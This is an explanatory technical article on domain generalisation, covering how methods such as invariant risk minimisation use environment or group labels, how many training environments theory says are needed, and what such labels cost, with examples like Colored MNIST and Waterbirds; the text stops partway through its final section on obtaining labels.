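# Domain generalisation methods that need multiple training environments or group labels, and what those requirements cost

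## What domain generalisation is, and what counts as an environment or a group

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on labelled data from several sources so that it works on a source it has never seen. The usual example is a classifier that distinguishes photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a neural network can do well in training by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had already documented that recognition systems that handled cows on alpine pastures missed or misclassified cows by the sea.

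Suppose now that the photographs come from two countries. In the first, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the second 90% do. The link between "cow" and "green" is strong in both countries but differs slightly, while the shape of a cow is the same in both. A learning method can use this difference only if it has a record of which country each photograph came from. Many domain generalisation methods therefore need a label for the source of every training example, in addition to the label the model has to predict ("cow" or "camel").

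### The problem set-up

An environment, or domain, is a data source or a condition under which data was collected, such as one hospital or one camera site. Formally, environment $e$ is a joint distribution $P^e(X, Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The learner has labelled examples from several training environments but none from the test environment.

What counts as one environment depends on the application. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use. In one, the environments are five hospitals that supplied tissue slides. In another, they are 323 camera traps, which are automatic cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. A dataset of molecules has 120,084 environments, one for each scaffold (the core structure that related molecules share). More recently, *WildIng* (2026) used camera-trap photographs from the African savanna and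 from the deserts and woodlands of the American Southwest to study how moving to a different continent affects a recognition model.

In the related problem of domain adaptation, the target is one particular environment, and the learner usually has unlabelled examples from it during training. A hospital that tunes a tumour classifier to its own slides is doing domain adaptation, whereas a company that wants to ship one classifier to hospitals it has never dealt with needs domain generalisation. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) complained in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* that adaptation has to be repeated for every new patient.

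The border between domain generalisation and domain adaptation is a bit blurry. In the original formulation of domain generalisation, the predictor receives unlabelled examples from the test environment, but only at prediction time and without retraining. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, say that the available data can be the same in both problems. They say the problems differ mainly in their goal, since adaptation aims for the best performance on one fixed target, while generalisation aims for good performance on a randomly drawn target. Most later work dropped the unlabelled test sample, as Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*. The term now usually means learning a classifier that takes a single input, with no information about where it came from.

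The difficulty of the problem depends on what changes between environments. Under covariate shift, the input distribution $P^e(X)$ varies, but the way labels depend on inputs, $P^e(Y \mid X)$, stays fixed. In Muandet and colleagues' example, the mix of blood cells differs from patient to patient, but a cell's type is a stable function of its chemical attributes. Under posterior drift, $P^e(Y \mid X)$ itself changes enough to change the best prediction for the same input. Zhu and colleagues have in mind cases like two annotators disagreeing about whether the same sentence is offensive.

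### Pooled training, worst-case risk and invariance

The obvious thing to do with data from several environments is to merge it and minimise the average error. This is pooled training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

$$\hat f_{\text{pool}} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the total number of training examples and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. The formula contains no $e$, so pooled training needs no environment labels. Zhu and colleagues instead weight every environment equally, so when environments differ in size, their version needs the labels to compute the weights. Pooled training is the field's baseline, and it has proved hard to beat.

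A low average can hide a very bad environment. The alternative is to ask how the model does in the environment where it does worst. Write $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$ for the expected loss, or risk, in environment $e$. The worst-case risk is then

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{A}} R^e(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all environments the model might meet, including those that nobody has sampled. A learner can compute the maximum over its training environments, but relating that to the maximum over $\mathcal{A}$ takes further assumptions. Some researchers use an average instead of the worst case. Blanchard and colleagues average over a random draw of new environments, and Koh and colleagues typically score the average error on unseen environments.

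A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data through a relation that changes in other environments. If $Z$ is the feature, then for some pair of environments $e$ and $e'$ and some value $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{e} \mid Z^{e} = z] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid Z^{e'} = z]$$

A spurious feature can be a strong predictor under this definition. For example, green pasture predicts cows very well as long as the photographs keep coming from the same places.

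An invariant predictor avoids such features. It consists of a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$ on top, such that the same $w$ is optimal in every environment:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

For the common loss functions, this means the expected label given the features must be the same in every environment where those feature values occur, which rules out the inequality above.

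Arjovsky and colleagues have a small example in which one can work all of this out by hand. Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ an effect of $Y$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, and the task is to predict $Y$ by linear regression. Regressing on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing on $X_2$ alone gives $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$, which is about 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. Regressing on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + 1)$, or about 0.91 and 0.95, and $X_1$ a weight of one minus that.

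Pooled training therefore relies almost entirely on $X_2$, which reduces error on the training data because $X_2$ tracks $Y$ more closely than $X_1$ does. But if a test environment fixes $X_2$ at a million, the pooled prediction becomes wildly wrong, while the rule $\hat Y = X_1$ is unaffected. This is the only linear rule whose risk stays finite over all the environments that Arjovsky and colleagues allow, and the two training environments are enough to identify it as the stable one.

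A predictor that uses no features is perfectly invariant but useless, so methods such as invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky et al.) search for features that are both stable and informative.

### Environments and groups

Much of the work on spurious features uses groups instead of environments. A group consists of the examples that share a class and an attribute, where an attribute is some property other than the class. For example, waterbirds photographed on land form a group, with "waterbird" as the class and "land background" as the attribute.

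Koh and colleagues put the two settings into one notation. Let $P_d$ be the distribution of the data in subset $d$, whether $d$ is a hospital or a demographic group. The training data are a mixture of these subsets, and so are the test data, with different weights:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

In domain generalisation, the test data come from subsets that were absent from training, such as a new hospital. In the group setting, which Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift, every test subset already occurs in the training data, and only the proportions change. A group that made up 1% of the training set might make up half of the data at test time.

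This makes the worst case much more tractable for groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the worst-group risk as

$$R(f) = \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a known, finite list of groups, and the training set contains examples from each. The loss on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the losses on each, so a model with a low worst-group risk also has a low risk on any mixture of them. This guarantee does not extend to groups missing from the list. The corresponding measure on test data is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

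Some real problems involve both new environments and groups already seen in training. For one dataset of satellite images in WILDS, the model must handle images from later years than any in the training data, and also do well in every region of the world. The regions are the same as in training, but some are rare.

Researchers in the two literatures borrow each other's methods because their training data have the same form. Each example consists of an input, a label and an index that records which subset the example belongs to. An algorithm runs the same way whether the index stands for a hospital or a demographic group. Koh and colleagues ran group DRO, a method that trains hardest on the group with the highest loss, with hospitals as its groups, and they ran invariance methods designed for environments on demographic groups. A method that runs on the data may still not help, since low loss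 on every training hospital does not guarantee low loss on a new one.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST as a test in which the spurious feature is known exactly. They started from MNIST, a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and proceeded as follows:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, so the shape of the digit agrees with it only 75% of the time.
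3. Colour the image red or green so that colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and 10% in the test environment.

Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, but its correlation with the label reverses at test time. A small neural network trained on the pooled environments reached 87.4% accuracy on them and 17.1% on the test environment, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of network reached 73.0% at test when given only greyscale images. No predictor that relies on shape alone can exceed 75%.

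In each of the three environments, a predictor that uses colour can be more accurate than the invariant predictor. Following the colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, and predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests is right 90% of the time in the test environment. The advantage of the invariant predictor is that its accuracy stays the same when the colours change.

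Colored MNIST also shows how closely related environments and groups can be. All three environments contain the same four groups (two labels times two colours), and the images within each group follow the same distribution in every environment, so only the group proportions differ. Somebody who had a colour label for each image could treat this as a group problem. Environment labels require less insight because they record only where an image came from, and the method has to infer that colour is the spurious feature.

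### Waterbirds

Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues constructed, is the standard example with groups. They cut birds out of the photographs in CUB, a dataset of bird species, and pasted them onto backgrounds from Places, a dataset of scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. Ocean and natural lake serve as water backgrounds, bamboo forest and broadleaf forest as land backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. The 4,795 training images divide into four groups, whose sizes *ExMap* (2024) tabulates:

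| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up just over 1% of the training data. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so that accuracy on rare groups is measured on a reasonable number of images. Sagawa and colleagues could do this because they controlled how the images were made. They note that users would typically take a validation set from the training data, and it would be just as skewed.

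A ResNet-50, a common image network at the time, fitted the training images perfectly in every group when trained on the pooled data. On test images it scored 97.3% on average, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, and 60.0% on the worst group. These figures are from 2019, but the dataset is still in use, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

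Classifiers fail on Waterbirds for a somewhat different reason than on Colored MNIST. In Colored MNIST the labels are noisy, and colour is the best predictor in the training data. In Waterbirds the label follows from the species, so a classifier using only the bird could in principle be right in all four groups, with no trade-off between accuracy and stability, but the network still uses the background. Unlike Colored MNIST, Waterbirds comes as a single training set with no environments, and it has group labels because its designers decided beforehand that background was the attribute to worry about.

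### Where the field came from

The founding paper, *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011), addressed the problem of automating the sorting of blood cells in flow cytometry, a technique that measures the physical and chemical properties of thousands of cells per sample. Experts sorted each patient's cells by hand, and the distribution of cells differs between patients. Blanchard, Lee and Scott trained a predictor on samples from ten people and tested it on samples from another 25. To classify a cell, the predictor used the patient's whole unlabelled sample as well as the cell itself. It misclassified 2.29% of the test cells, a very small improvement on the 2.32% for pooled training. In 2013, Muandet and colleagues gave the problem its present name and proposed learning a transformation of the inputs that makes the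 environments look alike while preserving the relation between input and label.

The idea of an invariant predictor has a separate origin, in statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, were after causes, and prediction was their means of finding them. If a set of variables consists of all the direct causes of $Y$ and nothing else, then the distribution of $Y$ given those variables stays the same when an experimenter interferes with anything except $Y$ itself. In the linear case this means that

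$$Y^e = \mu + X^e \gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

holds with the same coefficients $\gamma^*$ and the same noise distribution in every environment $e$, and the direct causes are the variables with non-zero coefficients. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests subsets of the variables for this property and keeps the variables common to all the subsets that pass. An environment here is an experimental condition, such as a set of measurements taken after knocking out a gene, and the user does not need to know what the intervention did.

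Arjovsky and colleagues adopted this notion of an environment but could not use the method unchanged. It is limited to linear models, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables, and it assumes that the measured variables can be causes, which is not true of a single pixel in a photograph of a cow. They therefore searched over learned features instead of subsets of variables.

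## Why environments must be labelled, and how many are needed

Recording which environment each training example came from costs money, but no algorithm can in general work out the environments from the pooled data instead, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN*. Published answers to how many environments are needed range from two to more than most projects could gather, mainly because researchers make different assumptions about how environments differ.

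### Two processes with the same pooled data

Take a binary label $Y$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two binary features $X_1$ and $X_2$. Half of the data come from environment 1 and half from environment 2. Lin and colleagues describe two processes that could have produced them:

- In the process where $X_1$ is stable, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and agrees with it 75% of the time in both environments. $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ and agrees with it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2.
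- In the process where $X_2$ is stable, $X_2$ causes $Y$ and agrees with it 85% of the time in both environments. $X_1$ is an effect of $Y$ and agrees with it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2.

Within an environment, whether one feature agrees with the label is independent of whether the other does, so the probability of each combination is a product. If $X_1$ is stable, both features equal the label with probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.600 in environment 1 and 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 in environment 2, which averages to 0.6375. If $X_2$ is stable, the products are 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.680 and 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595, and the average is again 0.6375. The other combinations work the same way:

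| | $X_1$ stable: env. 1 | env. 2 | pool | $X_2$ stable: env. 1 | env. 2 | pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equal $Y$ | 0.600 | 0.675 | **0.6375** | 0.680 | 0.595 | **0.6375** |
| Only $X_1$ equals $Y$ | 0.150 | 0.075 | **0.1125** | 0.120 | 0.105 | **0.1125** |
| Only $X_2$ equals $Y$ | 0.200 | 0.225 | **0.2125** | 0.170 | 0.255 | **0.2125** |
| Neither equals $Y$ | 0.050 | 0.025 | **0.0375** | 0.030 | 0.045 | **0.0375** |

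The two pool columns are the same, so an algorithm that receives only pooled data has to treat both processes alike, however much data there is.

Suppose the unstable feature agrees with the label 10% of the time in the test environment. The most accurate predictor on the pooled data copies $X_2$, which is right 85% of the time there. Its test accuracy is still 85% if $X_2$ is stable, but drops to 10% if $X_1$ is stable. Copying $X_1$ instead gives a test accuracy of 75% if $X_1$ is stable and 10% if $X_2$ is.

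With environment labels, the problem is easy. One counts how often each feature agrees with the target label in each environment and keeps the feature whose rate of agreement is the same in all of them.

Colored MNIST follows the process where $X_1$ is stable, with digit shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. So nothing in the pooled images shows that colour is the spurious feature. People find this obvious only because they already know that a digit's shape matters and its colour does not.

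Lin and colleagues then prove that the example is typical. They count the direct causes of $Y$ as the invariant features $X_v$, and write $X_s$ for the spurious ones. As long as the spurious features are associated with the label, there is always a second process that generates the same pooled distribution but has some of the old spurious features among its causes of $Y$. The proof rests on the fact that one can factor a joint distribution in any order:

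$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\, P(Y \mid X_s)\, P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

The right-hand side also describes a way to generate data by drawing $X_s$, then $Y$ given $X_s$, then $X_v$ given both. In this process, $X_s$ causes the label and $X_v$ is an effect of the label. If there are several invariant features, it is enough to swap one of them with the spurious features.

### What can stand in for labels

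The theorem rules out a method that works for every process, but a method can still work on some processes because its designer guessed right about them. Many label-free methods first train an ordinary model and use its mistakes to infer groups or environments. They rely on the guess that this model has mainly learned the spurious feature. The guess is correct for Colored MNIST but wrong for the process where $X_2$ is stable, because the better predictor there is also the stable one. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such guesses openly, which seems reasonable because the whole result depends on them.

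The other way out is to use auxiliary information $Z$ that comes with each example, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. An algorithm can try different ways $\rho$ of splitting the data by $Z$ and treat the parts as environments. Lin and colleagues give two conditions on $Z$. Writing $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ for the uncertainty that remains about the label (the conditional entropy), they are:

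$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every split } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0 \quad \text{for each spurious feature } X_s^k \text{ and some split } \rho$$

The first condition means that $Z$ gives no further information about the label once the invariant features are known. The second means that every spurious feature's relation to the label changes under at least one split. Given some further assumptions, their method finds the invariant features if and only if both conditions hold.

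Time and place can often meet the conditions for $Z$. The label itself cannot serve as $Z$, and neither can its direct causes or effects, because they violate the first condition. In a land-cover recognition task using satellite data, Lin and colleagues concluded that local climate was a flawed choice for the same reason, since it helps to predict what grows in a place.

An ordinary environment label is also a $Z$, so it should meet the same two conditions. If two hospitals diagnose identical slides differently, the hospital label fails the first condition, and the slides contain no invariant features. If a spurious feature has the same relationship to the diagnosis in every hospital, the label fails the second condition. More slides from the same hospitals would not fix this, but slides from a different hospital might.

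### The threshold in a linear model

In the two-process example, two environments are enough because there is only one spurious feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out what happens when there are more. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise, and the features follow from the label:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\; \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\; \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e)$$

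The invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment. The $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ have a mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the environment. The learner observes only $x$, an invertible mixture of the two. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment to isolate the effect of the number of environments $E$.

They then ask when invariant risk minimisation (IRM) succeeds, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues that looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. For a linear $f$ and linear features, the answer is a threshold:

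- If $E > d_e$, and the environments meet certain non-degeneracy conditions, every non-trivial solution that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features.
- If $E \leq d_e$, and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

Below the threshold, then, IRM fails even when someone solves its optimisation problem perfectly.

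To see why, consider a single feature with mean $\pm m$ (depending on the class) and variance $v$. The optimal classifier gives it the weight $2m/v$. If $m$ and $v$ change between environments but their ratio does not, the optimal weight stays the same and the feature looks invariant. With many spurious features, one can search for a weighted sum $p^\top z_e$ that has this property. Its mean is $p^\top \mu_e$ and its variance is $\lVert p \rVert^2 \sigma_e^2$, so the requirement is

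$$p^\top \mu_e = k\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

with some constant $k \neq 0$. This is one linear equation per environment, with $d_e$ unknown weights in $p$. As long as there are no more equations than unknowns and the means are linearly independent, a solution exists. Each additional environment adds an equation, until generally none remains.

Suppose two spurious features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, have means $(3, 0)$ and variance 1 each in environment 1, and means $(0, 3)$ and variance 2 each in environment 2. The sum $z_1 + 2z_2$ then has mean 3 and variance 5 in environment 1, and mean 6 and variance 10 in environment 2. Its optimal weight is $2 \times 3/5 = 1.2$ in environment 1 and $2 \times 6/10 = 1.2$ in environment 2, so it appears invariant.

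The spurious sum also predicts better than the invariant feature. If the invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the classes are balanced, it classifies 84% of examples correctly, while the spurious sum gets 91% in environment 1 and 97% in environment 2. If the signs of the spurious means flip at test time, the sum's accuracy falls to 9% and 3%. A third environment with means $(3, 3)$ and variance 1 would show that the sum is not invariant, since its optimal weight there is 3.6.

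Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove this in general. With $E \leq d_e$, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint. If the classes are not too unbalanced, this predictor makes fewer errors than the invariant predictor in each environment where its combination of spurious features separates the classes better than the invariant features do. Such separation is more likely the further $E$ falls below $d_e$.

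They tested the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six spurious dimensions, where the invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones 99.8%. With up to six environments, IRM generally behaved like pooled training and failed when the spurious correlations reversed. With more than six, it came close to the invariant predictor. In some runs it did so with exactly six, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point that the optimiser can easily miss.

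Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier put the sufficient number of environments at roughly $d - r + d/r$ for an input with $d$ dimensions and a representation of rank $r$. With eight spurious and two invariant dimensions, this comes to 13. For images, where $d$ is the number of pixels and $r$ is comparatively small, it is in the thousands. The later threshold is a large improvement because it depends on the number of spurious dimensions, not the size of the input.

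### Three training domains cover two spurious dimensions

Many image benchmarks have four domains, and researchers hold out one of them for testing. The remaining three are enough for two spurious dimensions, as the threshold implies, except when the method is IRM.

Algebra shows that one of the theorem's non-degeneracy conditions, which concerns the variances, cannot hold when there is exactly one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. IRM can then choose a feature that relies on the spurious one. For example, take one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and one spurious feature with mean 1 and variance 1 in environment 1 and mean 2 and variance 3 in environment 2. The mixture $(1+\sqrt{2})\,z_c + z_e$ has an optimal weight of exactly 1 in both environments. It classifies 90% of examples correctly in environment 1 and 93% in environment 2, against 84% for the invariant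 feature, so IRM selects the mixture. IRM's guarantee therefore starts at $d_e + 2$ environments, or four for two spurious dimensions.

A different method does reach the lower number. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, proposed an algorithm called ISR-Mean, which works as follows in the same linear model:

1. In each environment, average the inputs of one class.
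2. Find the directions in which these averages do not vary between environments.
3. Project all the data onto those directions and train an ordinary classifier on the pooled result.

The invariant features contribute the same amount to every environment's average, so the averages differ only because of the spurious features. Three averages form a triangle, which spans two directions. If there are two spurious dimensions, those directions account for both, and the remaining directions are invariant. In general, ISR-Mean needs $d_e + 1$ environments for $d_e$ spurious dimensions, and no environment's spurious mean can be an affine combination of the others. ISR-Mean avoids IRM's difficult optimisation because its second step is a standard principal component analysis.

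Wang and colleagues tested this on synthetic problems with five invariant and five spurious dimensions. On problems that matched the linear model, ISR-Mean performed as well as the ideal invariant predictor once there were more than five environments. IRM and the other methods needed more environments.

### Getting by with fewer

Stronger assumptions greatly reduce the number of environments a learner needs. Wang and colleagues' ISR-Mean compares only averages, while their ISR-Cov compares covariances. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, all the spurious features in an environment share one variance $\sigma_e^2$. If that variance differs between two environments, subtracting one class's covariance matrix in environment 2 from its covariance matrix in environment 1 cancels the invariant part and reveals every spurious direction. Two environments are then enough for any number of spurious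 dimensions. In the example above with means $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, the variance goes from 1 to 2, so ISR-Cov would succeed on the same data that mislead IRM.

More classes can also reduce the number of environments needed, because each environment provides separate averages for each class. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), an extension of the same work, shows that with $k$ classes about $d_e/k + 1$ environments are enough. Three training domains and ten classes would then cover about twenty spurious dimensions instead of two. For regression, which has no classes, the requirement stays at $d_e + 1$.

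Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, proposed a less brittle method that allows the covariance of the spurious features to take almost any form in each environment, as long as it includes some random variation. Their algorithm divides the environments into small batches. In the first round, it looks for the largest set of directions along which the feature covariances, given the label, match across all the environments in the first batch. It discards all other directions, then repeats the process on the remaining ones with the next batch. A spurious direction may match by chance in one batch but is unlikely to match again in a new one. With high probability, each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions and none of the invariant ones.

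The number of environments therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. A thousand dimensions need about ten rounds of halving, with a handful of environments each, instead of more than a thousand environments. The exact number depends on constants that the theorem does not specify. Chen and colleagues prove that even with the added randomness, IRM can still learn purely spurious features when $E \leq d_e$, and pooled training can do worse than guessing once the spurious means flip.

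In an experiment on synthetic data with three invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments between three and 15. The method did not carry over directly to images. On handwritten digits with added noise, the researchers expected the matching stage to miss the features that identify the digit, because it ignores how the features it keeps relate to the labels. They instead tested related methods that match features and train the classifier together.

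### The non-linear case

All of these counts assume a linear model. A few numbers completely determine a feature in such a model, so a feature that behaves well in enough environments must behave well in all of them. A neural network lacks this guarantee because it can compute one thing near its training data and something else further away.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a bad predictor. They draw a ball around the spurious features of each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's examples. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all features, weighted as pooled training would weight them. In high dimensions, almost no training examples fall outside the balls. With 100 spurious dimensions and a radius about 40% larger than the typical distance from the centre, at most four in a million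 do.

On the training data, this predictor is practically identical to the best invariant predictor, and IRM's penalty for it is close to zero. In a test environment whose spurious features lie outside the balls, it behaves like the pooled model. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a term that shrinks to zero as the test environment moves further away. This error bound requires the training environments to be similar enough that one pooled classifier does reasonably well in each of them, which is the usual situation when people worry about spurious features.

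The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Training a real network might well produce a simpler one. Even so, the construction works for any number of environments, so having many of them no longer provides a guarantee unless they nearly cover the space of possible environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that pooled training should do just as well in that case.

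### Diversity and recent theory

Even in the linear case, $d_e + 1$ environments are no use if they are near-copies of each other. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study a linear model with $d$ dimensions, $k$ invariant and $d - k$ spurious. Their sufficient condition is that the differences between environments cover all $d - k$ spurious directions, which again takes at least $d - k + 1$ environments. Fewer can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure. If the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant ones.

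Zhou and colleagues also derive how many examples each environment has to supply:

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

$\gamma$ measures how far apart the environments are in their spurious features, and the formula assumes that they differ in all spurious directions. Doubling the number of equally diverse environments halves the number of examples needed from each, while doubling $\gamma$ cuts it to a quarter, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

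In Zhou and colleagues' synthetic experiments, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Ten times as much data raised it from 70% to 100%, but the different starting points make the two gains hard to compare. Their Waterbirds results are weaker evidence. IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86% in the "high diversity" setting, but they created that setting by removing the shared correlation between bird and background, which makes the problem easier for any method. Pooled training improved even more, from 68% to 84%.

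Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, splits the vague demand for "diverse" environments into two conditions that can fail separately. First, the way each effect of the label arises must change in at least one environment, or a learner may keep that effect as if it were stable. Second, each cause of the label must shift in at least one environment, or a learner may drop it without noticing, since the remaining features look stable without it. When both conditions hold, the sets of variables that pass the invariance test are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and none of the effects. Several sets usually qualify, because adding a variable that is neither a cause nor an effect doesn't affect whether a set passes, and the smallest contains only the direct causes.

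*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small examples of this ambiguity. With two features and two environments, both a single feature and the pair look invariant. A third environment leaves only one of these sets, and which one depends on the case. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) gives an optimistic result, that three environments (one base and two auxiliary) are enough to identify the whole causal graph of any acyclic system with invertible mechanisms, provided the shifts between environments follow an invariance principle. This result suits tables of measured variables better than photographs.

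A learner may have enough environments to determine the answer and still be unable to compute it efficiently. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether two environments share any non-trivial invariant linear predictor, so no algorithm can do this efficiently in all cases unless P equals NP. This holds even when the learner knows the exact covariances and the environments are diverse enough to single out the right variables. ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov are fast because their model has much more structure than the worst case. On synthetic data built to contain many near-invariant decoys, Zhou and colleagues found that exhaustive search matched the accuracy of the best efficient method with as little as 1/27 of the samples.

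Finite data also cause errors that theorems assuming unlimited data do not account for. Patel tested procedures for checking whether a set of variables is invariant, configured to reject a truly invariant set 5% of the time. Two natural designs rejected such sets 49.3% and 100% of the time.

### How closely real data fit these models

Nobody knows how many spurious dimensions a real dataset has. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more of them than there are environments, and call having more environments than spurious dimensions "perhaps unlikely". If that condition is taken literally, the five hospitals in the WILDS tissue dataset would be enough for at most four spurious dimensions, even if none were held out, and differences in staining, scanners and patients could easily account for that many. The 323 camera traps would be enough for up to 322, but only if the sites differed in that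 many independent ways.

Real data are too far from linear for Wang and colleagues to apply their algorithms directly, so they applied them to features extracted by a trained network. On Waterbirds they treated the two backgrounds as two environments. For a network trained on the pooled data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. Two environments were enough for a large improvement, which suggests that the background occupies few dimensions in the network's features. But labelling the background is much more informative than labelling the photographer, for example, because the background is the spurious attribute. When Wang and colleagues started from features of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, ISR-Cov raised worst-group accuracy only from 53.0% to 55.8%, while ISR-Mean raised it to 71.8%. ISR-Cov needs the fewest environments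 in theory, but it seems to depend more on having suitable features.

Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction between benchmarks. They think Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender) roughly fit their theory, since each has a strong spurious signal with few dimensions. The image collections in DomainBed, a widely used test suite for domain generalisation, fit it less well because their shifts are subtler and span many dimensions. Unfortunately, these shifts seem closer to what a hospital or a camera network would face.

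The theorems require a model to work in every possible test environment, including ones where all the correlations reverse, which rarely happens at a new hospital. With too few training environments the guarantee no longer holds, but a model may still do well in places that resemble those environments.

Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much the correlation between each of a trained network's features and the label varies across environments, by subtracting the lowest correlation from the highest. This range is more useful than $d_e$ for planning data collection. In the process where $X_1$ is stable, the range is 0 for $X_1$ and 0.2 for $X_2$. If the range is small for nearly all features, the environments are too alike to separate stable features from spurious ones, and data from a new and different site usually helps more than additional data from the old ones.

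## Obtaining environment and group labels, and what they cost

Environment labels are often free because whoever collects the data usually knows where and when it came from. Group labels usually cost money because someone has to record an attribute of every example, such as the background of a photograph. Labels of either kind can be wrong or too coarse, and the law restricts collecting some personal attributes.

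### Labels that come with the data

A pathology archive normally records which hospital each slide came from, and a camera trap records the time of each photograph. Arjovsky and colleagues list locations, times, measuring circumstances and experimental conditions among the things that can define an environment, so a project that logs any of these already has environment labels. The labels take up very little storage, since two bytes are enough to identify any of the 323 camera traps in WILDS.

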